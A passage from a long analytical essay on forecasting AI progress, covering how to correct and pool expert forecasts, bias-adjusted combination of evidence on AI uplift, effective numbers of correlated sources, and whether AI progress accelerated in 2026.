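The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was less accurate in forecasting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, an apparent error of four years. The experts probably underestimated progress, but this result alone can't show by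 how much. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and if five such models took the test, at least one would do so about 22% of the time.

The best-known error in the other direction is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of its own scenario's pace, and it later raised that figure to about 75%. It had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast.

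The 65% also depends on averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. For the time horizon, progress was 66% as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as the curve their model should have produced. Their low grade for uplift may also be too harsh. The AI Futures Project says it set the starting level too high, before METR published its trial of developers. If so, uplift could have grown about as fast as predicted from a lower start.

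FRI's benchmark forecasts underestimated AI progress and *AI 2027* overestimated it, so a general correction based on either one would make the other less accurate. Corrections have to be specific to a source and a kind of question, and they should use verified outcomes and starting values.

### Rescaling predicted growth

For quantities that grow exponentially, it is best to correct the forecast number of doublings. In spring 2026, FRI asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

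1. Convert the forecast into doublings. From 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings. The forecast covers 8.4 months, so the experts expected one doubling every 7.1 months.
2. Convert the outcome in the same way. From 1.5 to 3.1 hours is 1.05 doublings.
3. Divide actual by predicted growth over the same period. The result is a pace factor, by which we can multiply the growth in the source's next forecast.

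The third step gives a badly wrong result here if the period is the 18 days from the start of the survey to METR's update. The experts' pace implies 0.08 doublings in that time, which gives a pace factor of almost 13. Applying that factor to the whole forecast gives a horizon of about 44,000 hours by December, or more than 20 working years. The best horizon jumps when METR measures a new model and stays flat in between, so a pace factor is only meaningful over a period long enough to contain several jumps.

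Waiting until the end of the year is better, but the factor could still be almost anything, depending on what follows the jump.

| Growth after 8 May | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Pace factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 hours | 0.9 |
| One doubling every 7.1 months | 6.6 hours | 1.8 |
| One doubling every 4 months | 12 hours | 2.5 |

The jump is also poor evidence about the experts' judgement. METR had evaluated Mythos Preview in March, before the survey opened, so the starting value of 1.5 hours was already out of date. Much of the error may therefore be in the starting level rather than the growth rate. The measurement is also noisy, with an interval for the model's 50% horizon that spans 2.7 doublings, more than twice the growth the experts predicted for the rest of the year. Since the survey ran until 11 May, some panelists may have answered after seeing the result.

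When a source has a short record, a forecaster can correct for only part of its average past error. Suppose chance typically makes a source's yearly forecasts miss by one doubling, and a typical source has a lasting bias of half a doubling. The best share of the average past error to apply is then n/(n + 4), where n is the number of independent questions and 4 is the squared ratio of chance to bias. After one question the share is 20%, so a forecast that was one doubling too low justifies raising the next one by only 0.2 doublings, or 15%. After 12 independent questions the share is 75%, but 12 benchmarks that all rose because of the same new training method count as far fewer than 12 questions.

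Updating an old starting value doesn't require the same caution. The median expert also expected models to reach 8 hours at 80% success by 2030. If we take mid-2030 as the date, getting there from 1.5 hours requires one doubling every 21 months. Starting from 3.1 hours, models would reach 8 hours at the same slow rate in autumn 2028, almost two years earlier.

This pace is a third of the one the experts gave for 2026. At one doubling every 7.1 months, models would reach 8 hours in early 2027. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but the wording of the questions may also have produced some of the difference, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys. One question asked for a value at a fixed date, and the other asked for a date at a fixed value. A forecaster should choose which answer to use before applying any pace factor.

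### Pooling the answers

Pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than one person's. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But it didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The main methods of pooling forecasts can give very different results. The table shows the results for five invented forecasts of the same event, first as given and then with one forecaster far more certain that the event won't happen.

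| Method | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Average log odds | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Average log odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.0% |

Changing one forecast from 2% to 0.01% hardly changes the mean, even though the second probability is 200 times smaller. The mean is therefore a good choice when we don't trust such extreme probabilities. Adamczewski found that for the AI Impacts data, the mean gives roughly the same result as averaging log odds after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%.

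The median resists typing errors and wild answers, and it gives the same result whether we pool probabilities or years. This is a big advantage for dates. When respondents were asked how many years until a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. The median works badly when opinion is polarised. When asked whether machines could do every occupation by 2080, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near one, so a few people changing sides could move the median a long way.

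Averaging log odds uses the most information and suits small groups of practised forecasters whose probabilities are reliable even when as low as 1%. But a single answer of 0% makes the average 0%, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method for the survey.

The last row of the table shows extremizing, which means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each sees different evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33, so somebody who had seen both would have odds of 5.4, or a probability of 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, while doubling the log odds gives 84%. Extremizing therefore helps when forecasters know different things. If both people had seen the same evidence, 70% would already be right, and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

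Multiplying a forecast's log odds by 1.5 can also move it in the wrong direction. If similar events happen 5% of the time and the group says 20%, the group's evidence suggests that this event is more likely than usual, but the multiplication lowers the forecast to 11%. Multiplying the forecast's distance from 5% in log odds by 1.5 instead raises it to 35%.

There is little evidence on whether AI forecasts need extremizing. For 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier Metaculus series, Prieto found signs of underconfidence. His estimate implies multiplying the log odds by about 2, but the interval runs from 1 (no change) to almost 7. Extremizing makes a biased forecast worse. Doubling the log odds of the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal would have turned it into about 1 chance in 1,800. A forecaster should correct for bias before extremizing.

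Whichever method we use, the pooled range should include disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from this disagreement, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical expert's range is therefore about 30% too narrow to represent the whole panel.

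### How far a short record reaches

Forecasters with a good record tend to keep it, according to a growing body of research noted by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. They studied people in geopolitical forecasting tournaments over two seasons and used past accuracy to identify skilled forecasters. The research supports giving people with a good record more weight on similar questions.

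Forecasters' short-run records don't show whose view of the distant future to trust. In FRI's 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected this later. When both groups have equally good records, weighting by record barely changes the pooled estimate of that date.

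Some researchers have looked for other signs of skill to use when questions take years to resolve. The signs in Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include "intersubjective" measures, which compare forecasters with one another instead of with outcomes. These measures are available immediately, but they can't detect an error the whole group shares. Sarma and colleagues call extending track records to long-range questions an open problem, and suggest tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

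Surprising near-term progress also doesn't necessarily change forecasts of distant milestones. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the 50% date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, but the 50% date for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 researchers who answered both surveys, the latter moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. Researchers apparently thought that progress on milestones like the bestseller had little bearing on when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

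A long forecast therefore needs correcting part by part. Someone in 2026 might expect full automation in 2040, with four years until models reach a certain test score and ten more until they can do everything else. If test scores have risen 1.5 times as fast as this person predicted in the past, the first four years shrink to 2.7, and the date moves to late 2038. Dividing all 14 years by 1.5 would give 2035, but the correction comes from forecasts of test scores, and nobody has a record of forecasting the other obstacles that take up the last ten years.

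The AI Futures Project does something similar with its scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the original pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and late 2028. But the project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which can't be seen in a record from 2025. With that slowdown included, its range at the 65% pace is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

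## Combining estimates that share errors

A forecaster who has corrected a staff poll, a code count and a trial for bias has three estimates of uplift, which probably disagree. Averaging them is difficult because every correction is uncertain and some errors affect all three. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a treatment from several flawed studies, and their methods also work for evidence about AI.

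### Correcting before averaging

Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from several studies. In its standard form it takes no account of bias, so a large biased study can easily outweigh a small careful one. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, proposed correcting each study first:

1. Define the target question.
2. Describe an ideal version of each study, which does perfectly what the researchers set out to do.
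3. Compare the real study with its ideal version to find internal biases. Compare the ideal version with the target question to find external biases.
4. Estimate the size of each bias and how uncertain that estimate is.
5. Subtract the expected bias from each result and add the uncertainty about it to the result's variance. Then average the results, giving more weight to those with less total variance.

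Suppose a company polls its staff about uplift. The ideal poll would measure these employees' uplift exactly, so any error they make in judging their own speed is an internal bias. If the poll is used to estimate uplift across the whole industry, the difference between this company's uplift and other companies' uplift is an external bias.

Turner and colleagues estimated the size of a bias by asking assessors for a range that was twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. An assessor might say that the poll is too high by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.3. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2, becomes the expected bias. Half the width of the range, 0.5 in natural logs, becomes the uncertainty. Natural logs are convenient because a small error such as 0.1 is about 10%.

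If y is the log of a reading, s its noise, b the expected bias and u the uncertainty about that bias, then

w = 1/(s² + u²)

combined estimate = Σw(y − b)/Σw

standard error = 1/√Σw

where w is the weight of each reading. If the corrected results still disagree by more than their errors can explain, Turner and colleagues add a further term to every variance.

Some biases grow with the effect, so subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct them well. If people who report an uplift of 4 have really doubled their output, we could divide every report by 2, which subtracts a fixed amount from its logarithm. But somebody who reports 1.44 would then seem to have slowed down. Halving the logarithm may be more realistic, since it turns 4 into 2 and 1.44 into 1.2. Turner and colleagues use a separate formula for biases of this kind.

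A test of the method used eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a baby in a later pregnancy. Only one study was a randomised trial. A standard meta-analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning the injection reduced the odds of producing antibodies by 72%. Correcting for bias changed the ratio only to 0.25, but the interval widened to 0.11 to 0.56 because the variance almost tripled.

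The British body that assesses treatments had taken the more familiar approach of relying mainly on the two most relevant studies. But the correction changed those two studies' results the most, so the remaining evidence still needs correcting after weak evidence is discarded.

Nobody knows the true effect of the injection, so the example can't show that the corrected estimate is more accurate. The four assessors' separate judgements gave ratios from 0.25 to 0.31, but all four co-wrote the paper and could have made the same mistakes. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, warn that when experts' assumptions are wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong too.

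Medicine has some data to check such judgements against. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* (Rhodes et al., 2019) reports that a study of 228 meta-analyses found that poor randomisation and a lack of blinding exaggerated effects by about 10% on average. AI has no similar collection, and METR's first trial of developers is too small and too old to substitute for one.

### An invented example

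The figures in this example are invented. Three sources estimate uplift at the same company. The poll has little noise because many people answered, but its estimate is probably far too high. The trial is not expected to be biased, but it has few participants. Noise and uncertainty are in natural logs.

| | Staff poll | Code count | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
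| Expected bias | 2 times too high | 1.25 times too high | None |
| Uncertainty about the bias | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Corrected reading | 2.0 | 2.24 | 2.0 |
| Total variance | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Weight | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

If we first ignore bias, the weights are 1/0.1² = 100 for the poll, 100 for the code count and 1/0.3² = 11 for the trial. The logs of the three readings are 1.39, 1.03 and 0.69, and their weighted average is 1.18, which corresponds to an uplift of 3.3. The standard error is 1/√211, or 0.07. Going 1.645 standard errors either side of the average gives a 90% range for the uplift of 2.9 to 3.6. This range is too narrow, because readings this far apart would occur only about 1% of the time if noise were the only error.

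The next step is to correct for bias by dividing each reading by its expected bias, which gives 2.0, 2.24 and 2.0. The poll's variance is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, so its weight falls from 100 to 3.8, and its share of the total weight falls from 47% to 20%. The average of the logs is now 0.75, or an uplift of 2.1. The standard error is 1/√19.4, or 0.23, which gives a range of 1.5 to 3.1.

Finally, suppose the target is uplift across the industry, and this company's uplift typically differs from the industry's by 0.3. This error affects all three readings equally, so averaging can't reduce it. We add it after combining them, which raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.3² = 0.14 and the standard error to 0.38. The estimate is still 2.1, but the range is now 1.1 to 3.9.

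| Method | Uplift | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 3.3 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Less weight for uncertain sources, but no correction | 2.7 | 1.9 to 4.0 |
| Bias corrected | 2.1 | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Bias corrected, with a shared error | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |

Giving biased sources less weight isn't enough. In the table, it removes only about half as much error as correcting them does, because two of the three readings are still too high.

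Because of the shared error, even a thousand more estimates from this company could not narrow the 90% range beyond about 1.3 to 3.5. The original method does not account for shared errors. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that biases are probably correlated between studies, and that their results therefore still look more certain than they should.

Some sources, such as the audit of SWE-bench Pro, give only a bound. A bound has no central value to average, but it can still rule out part of the combined range.

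### How many sources there really are

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case is n equally accurate sources, each with error variance σ², where every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

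σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of k independent sources would have a variance of σ²/k. If we set the two equal and solve for k, we get the effective number of sources:

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent sources. However many such sources we add, the equivalent number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

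| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that an extra expert usually adds surprisingly little when their errors are correlated with those of the others. Jacobs (1995) notes in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that experts' opinions are typically highly correlated.

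The formula uses the correlation between the measures' errors, not between their readings. Two perfect measures of AI progress would have no errors, but their readings would correlate perfectly because both would follow the truth. We therefore can't use the close match between Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale and METR's time horizons to determine how many errors they share.

We rarely know the truth well enough to measure errors directly, so we have to estimate ρ, the share of the error variance that the sources have in common, from the causes of the errors. If each source has an independent error and a shared error, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, ρ is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. If the shared error's standard deviation is only 0.1, ρ is 0.1. This calculation should include uncertainty about bias, because an unknown bias that affects every source is often the largest shared error.

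In the invented example, the sources differ in accuracy, so we compare variances instead. With the shared error included, the code count alone has a variance of 0.19, and all three sources combined have a variance of 0.14. Together, the three are therefore about as informative as 1.3 code counts with independent errors.

Costa's figure of 1.85 effective sources for the public record measures how concentrated the results were in a few research programmes. It doesn't measure how far the results share errors, because two programmes can make the same mistake, and one programme can run two tests with different weaknesses.

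### Sources with different weaknesses

The formula implies that a mediocre source of a new kind can be worth more than a good source of a familiar kind. Suppose a forecaster has one staff poll, with noise of 0.1 and a bias that is uncertain by 0.4. Its total error is 0.41. The forecaster could add one of these sources:

| Added source | Error after combining |
|---|---|
| Another poll with the same unknown bias | 0.41 |
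| A code count with the same total error but an unrelated bias | 0.29 |
| A small trial with a total error of 0.7 and an unrelated bias | 0.36 |

The second poll barely helps, because it only reduces noise that was already small. The trial is much less accurate than either poll, but it still reduces the error by about 14%.

Triangulation is epidemiologists' term for using sources with unrelated weaknesses. It works best when the biases have opposite signs. If a poll biased upward gives 2.0 and a trial biased downward gives 1.2, the true value lies between them, apart from noise, even if we don't know the size of either bias. If two polls biased upward give 2.0 and 2.1, we learn only that the true value is probably below 2.0.

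Opposite biases don't necessarily cancel out, though. Villner and Bottai discuss the hope that averaging randomised trials, which often leave out part of the target population, with observational studies, which are more prone to confounding, will give an unbiased result. The average is unbiased only if one kind of study overestimates, the other underestimates, and their errors are equal in size after weighting. If one estimate is 40% too high and the other 10% too low, their geometric mean is still 12% too high.

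The next table lists three weaknesses that affect several of the main kinds of evidence on AI.

| Evidence | Favours tasks that are easy to grade | Relies on people judging their own work | A company chose what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | No | Partly |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's internal success rates | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's staff polls | No | Yes | Yes |
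| METR's survey of technical workers | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's count of merged code | No | No | Yes |

Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons mostly strengthens the evidence about gradable tasks. When Anthropic's polls and METR's survey both report large gains, respondents in both groups may be overestimating themselves. METR's horizons and METR's survey share none of these three weaknesses, but they measure different things, so we would need a model of how ability turns into output to compare them.

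Expert forecasts are hard to place in the table because experts have seen much of the other evidence. If a panel predicts a four-month doubling time after looking at METR's chart, averaging its forecast with the chart's trend counts the same data twice. The forecast adds information only to the extent that the experts know something that isn't in the chart. Asking them what they based their answers on would help a forecaster judge this.

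### Choosing the weights

The bias formula needs an error estimate for every source, and a forecaster may not trust those estimates. The main alternatives are to weight the sources equally, by past accuracy, or by judgement.

Combining estimates with equal weights works surprisingly well. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. In one competition, researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic time series. They combined the forecasts in two ways, and the simple average did better.

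In the invented example, an equally weighted average of the corrected readings gives 2.1, with a range of 1.1 to 3.9. Both match the results from the calculated weights to one decimal place. An equally weighted average of the uncorrected readings gives 2.8, so correcting the readings matters much more here than choosing the weights.

Equal weights work badly when one source is much worse than another. Averaging two independent, unbiased sources is more accurate than using the better one alone only if the worse one's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the limit falls to 1.23 times. A forecaster who has a careful trial and a casual poll with similar weaknesses may do better to ignore the poll than to average the two equally.

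Weights based on past accuracy need a long record. Suppose two sources are equally accurate, and we weight them by the inverse of their mean squared error on five past questions each. About one time in ten, the luckier source will get at least 83% of the weight. With 20 questions each, it will get at least 68% about as often. Economists who forecast inflation every quarter can build that record, but most AI indicators have existed for only a few years, and their tests keep changing.

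Correlations are even harder to use. Clemen reports that weighted averages based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and that later studies confirmed it was usually better to ignore correlations when setting weights. Suppose a trial gives an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.3, and a poll gives 3 with a standard error of 0.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight for the poll is 8%, and the combined estimate is 2.1. If the correlation is 0.8, the optimal weight is −30%, and the combined estimate is 1.7, lower than either original estimate. That could be right if we knew the correlation exactly, but we usually have only a rough guess.

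We still need correlations to calculate the range. A sensible compromise is to set the weights as if the errors were independent, then widen the range to account for the errors the estimates share. If we are unsure of the correlation, we can calculate the range once with a low value and once with a high one.

Adding more forecasters soon helps little, whatever the weights. One study in Clemen's review recommended consulting 6 to 20 forecasters, and another found that the first two or three provided most of the improvement. The formula for effective sources suggests these findings are compatible. With a correlation of 0.3, three forecasters provide about 60% of the error reduction that an unlimited number would, and six provide nearly 80%. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that adding experts and adding methods both improved accuracy, with diminishing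 returns.

Judgement is unavoidable when there is no record, but it is better to use it to estimate the biases than to set the weights. Villner and Bottai describe a scheme in which randomised trials get a quality weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Nobody can tell from these weights in which direction a registry study is wrong, so nobody can correct it or check the judgement later. A claim that a poll's estimate is probably double the true value is easier to argue about, and a trial could show that the claim is wrong.

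### Combining reference classes and models

Many forecasts about AI combine looser evidence than polls and trials, such as comparisons with earlier technologies. For such cases, Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposed a method that uses both outside and inside views. An outside view predicts that something will go the way similar things (its reference class) have gone. An inside view predicts from the details of how the thing works. Muehlhauser recommends combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view if one knows something important about the case.

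Muehlhauser wanted to avoid "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own comparison and the argument makes no progress. One person might compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, and another with technologies that attracted a lot of attention but little investment. His method gives both comparisons some weight. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

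The inside-view adjustment should include only information that the combined views leave out. In Muehlhauser's example, a diner uses reviews and a friend's advice to choose a restaurant, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. The reviewers hadn't eaten the fruit, so adjusting for it makes sense. But if a forecast of AI progress extrapolates a trend that rising chip purchases helped to produce, raising the forecast because companies are buying more chips would be a mistake. Only an unusually large or small rise in purchases would justify an adjustment.

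Muehlhauser's best example of a successful inside view is less clear than it seems. The speed of single computer processors had grown for decades, so an outside view implied further growth, but engineers who understood the physics could foresee the slowdown of 2004. A researcher who looked into the case for Muehlhauser found warnings in industry reports of a possible barrier in 2003–2005. But the reports from 2001 to 2005 still listed future speeds, described as targets rather than predictions, that turned out to be far too high. The engineers had identified an obstacle, but the warnings don't show that they predicted it would stop progress.

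In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) argues that choosing a reference class already requires a model of the world. Tesla's share price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but that range was a poor guide to its future price when the current price was $1,800. Someone who treats share prices as random walks would start from the current price and look at how much share prices usually move in six months. Once the model is right, it matters less which shares we compare with Tesla.

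When a reader asked in the discussion of Manheim's essay how to weight the reference classes, Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but not the real answer, and that understanding causes would help more than finding better classes. Another reader thought a good combination could often beat a plain average, because some models are less applicable, less robust, or too similar to the others. For AI, Manheim's advice to look for causes is useful where we understand the mechanism, as with faulty test items. But when we forecast the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet, choosing between causal models may be as hard as choosing between reference classes.

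A stronger objection is to how people use the method. Some forecasters list a few outside views and a few inside views, then weight them by intuition, perhaps believing that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments support this. Critics point out that Tetlock gives more specific advice. He recommends breaking a question into parts, starting each part from how often similar things have happened, adjusting cautiously, looking for other perspectives, and combining the results. Critics also complain that "outside view" has come to include loose analogies and deference to experts, which the evidence for reference classes doesn't cover. Sorting arguments into inside and outside views may then be no better than sorting them in some other way.

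Defenders reply that the rough method is acceptable for a quick estimate, and that the two categories remind non-experts to put less trust in their own models. The critics answer that we could tell non-experts directly to defer more and to use reference classes only when they have good ones. They accept that the rough method is probably better than intuition alone, because it forces people to consider more evidence first.

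The critics are right that a label such as "outside view" doesn't justify giving an argument more weight. Their objection is weaker against the bias method, which also uses judgement but applies it to separate, clearly defined questions, such as how much a particular poll exaggerates.

Combining models can also predict better than trying to find the correct one. Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is true. Suppose the gap between tests and real work stays constant in one model and widens in another. If each month's data fit the constant-gap model 1.5 times as well, it will have 98% of the weight after ten months. But the gap might be constant for some kinds of work and widening for others, in which case a mixture would predict better than either model. A reader of Muehlhauser's post cites research in which averaging over possible mixtures gave better results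 than averaging over single models.

### How adjustment goes wrong

A correction can add errors of its own, and four mistakes are especially easy to make.

| Mistake | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one error twice | The total correction is larger than any measured gap | Write down the cause of each correction |
| Scrutinising only unwelcome evidence | Long lists of faults for some sources and none for others | Ask the same questions about every source |
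| Choosing weights after seeing the answer | The weights have changed since the first calculation | Fix the weights in advance and try alternatives |
| Averaging different quantities | Readings fall into separate groups after correction | State what each reading measures and convert it first |

Forecasters often correct for the same bias twice when two studies measure it in different ways. In a poll, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold uplift, about twice what the code count implied. A forecaster might therefore halve the reported figure, then divide it by 1.5 because the developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by that factor, which would leave 1.3. But the gap between the poll and the code count already includes any such misjudgement, so the second correction probably removes the same error again.

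Turner and colleagues found a similar problem in their own work. They had treated the dose and timing of the anti-D injections as independent biases, but later thought a single bias would have been better. Treating two related corrections as independent makes the range too narrow, even when both are justified. Two biases that are each uncertain by 0.3 have a combined uncertainty of 0.42 if they are independent and 0.6 if they always go together.

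Checking only the estimates that seem wrong in one direction can bias the result, even if every individual correction is sound. Suppose a forecaster has ten estimates, and a close look at any of them would justify reducing it by a fifth. If the forecaster examines only the five that seem too high, the average falls by about a tenth, or slightly more, when it should fall by a fifth. Now suppose a close look would find as many reasons to raise estimates as to lower them. A forecaster who examines only the high ones, and stops at the first fault that lowers each, will end up with an average that is too low. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it followed up only with the five staff whose survey answers implied more risk.

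Checking whether the forecaster asked the same questions about every source is a more reliable test than looking at the direction of the corrections, because most known biases in some kinds of AI evidence push estimates in the same direction. It also helps to have two people with opposite expectations each look for faults in all the evidence.

Turner and colleagues recommend judging external biases without knowing a study's results. Internal biases are harder to judge this way, because assessors who work in the field may already know the results. For politically sensitive decisions, they suggest having the interested parties approve the assessors in advance and making the completed assessments public. A forecaster working alone can at least write down the expected biases before calculating the combined estimate.

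The corrected readings in the invented example agree so closely that they would be suspicious in a real case. They were 2.0, 2.24 and 2.0, although their errors ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Independent errors of that size would produce such close agreement only about 3% of the time. The forecaster might have chosen bias factors that made the readings match, perhaps without realising it.

Someone who has already seen the answer can still show how much it depends on their choices. In the example, changing the weights hardly matters because the corrected readings are close together. But if we assume the poll has no expected bias and keep its uncertainty of 0.5, the combined uplift rises from 2.1 to 2.4. Villner and Bottai describe a more systematic approach, in which researchers calculate the result for a set of plausible weights and report the lowest and highest values.

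Averaging different quantities is the most basic mistake, and better weights can't fix it. The geometric mean of the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls and the 1.9-fold speed-up in its models' progress is 4.8, which is an estimate of neither. Villner and Bottai give a similar example from medicine, where the overall average from combining studies of animals with studies of people may be relevant to neither group.

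A large disagreement that remains after correction can be a sign of this mistake. Turner and colleagues say they would then suspect a problem with the corrections or with combining the studies at all. Adding a term to every variance would make the disagreement look statistically acceptable, but the average might still have no clear meaning. The forecaster should first ask what observation would show each reading to be wrong. If the answers differ, the forecaster should either convert the readings, for example with the formula that turns researcher uplift into the pace of research, or keep separate estimates.

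## Whether AI progress sped up in 2026, worked step by step

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025. Yet the best public models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen at a steady rate since September 2024. Both findings can be right, because "AI progress sped up" can mean several things.

### Three separate questions

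| Question | Target quantity | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Did public models' test scores rise faster? | Yearly gain of the best released models from any company, in 2026 | September 2024 to late 2025 |
| Did Anthropic's test scores rise faster? | Yearly gain of Anthropic's best models, released or not, from October 2025 to October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Did AI itself cause a speed-up? | Anthropic's pace in October 2026 | The pace it would have had without AI |

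Each answer is a factor, where 1 means no change. None of the questions is about real work, where Naam's comparison suggests progress has been slower than on tests.

The answer depends on the baseline as much as the target. Progress had already sped up in 2024, so growth in 2026 can look fast compared with 2023 but ordinary compared with 2025.

### The acceleration of 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI looked for bends in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. It used the same procedure for each:

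1. Fit eight curves to the data up to a certain date. They ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. One candidate was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.
2. Use each curve to predict the later results.
3. Add one more result to the data and repeat. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.
4. Leave out single results or blocks of results, and see whether a different curve would have won.

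Predicting unseen data is a fairer test than fitting known data, because fitting favours curves with more parameters. The pair of lines predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

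WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The lack of acceleration would fit a speed-up limited to the kinds of tasks companies train for. But the WeirdML data go back only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

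In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so either the April date is several months too early or reasoning models were not the only cause. Both accelerations began more than a year before 2026.

The next step is to check whether the trend has changed again. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. From OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) to Google's Gemini 3 Pro (154.0), released 14 months later, the rate was 14.7 points a year. If the average over the two years to September 2026 was 14, the rate since Gemini 3 Pro has been about 13, or 0.9 times as fast. But OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4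 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the public rate.

Neither figure suggests a large change, but both are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. An error of 3 points in one score changes a growth rate measured over ten months by nearly 4 points a year, or a quarter of the usual rate.

### One model above the line

The argument about 2026 began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic reported that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained 13.6 points a year on AECI, its own version of the ECI, and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. This put Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the trend.

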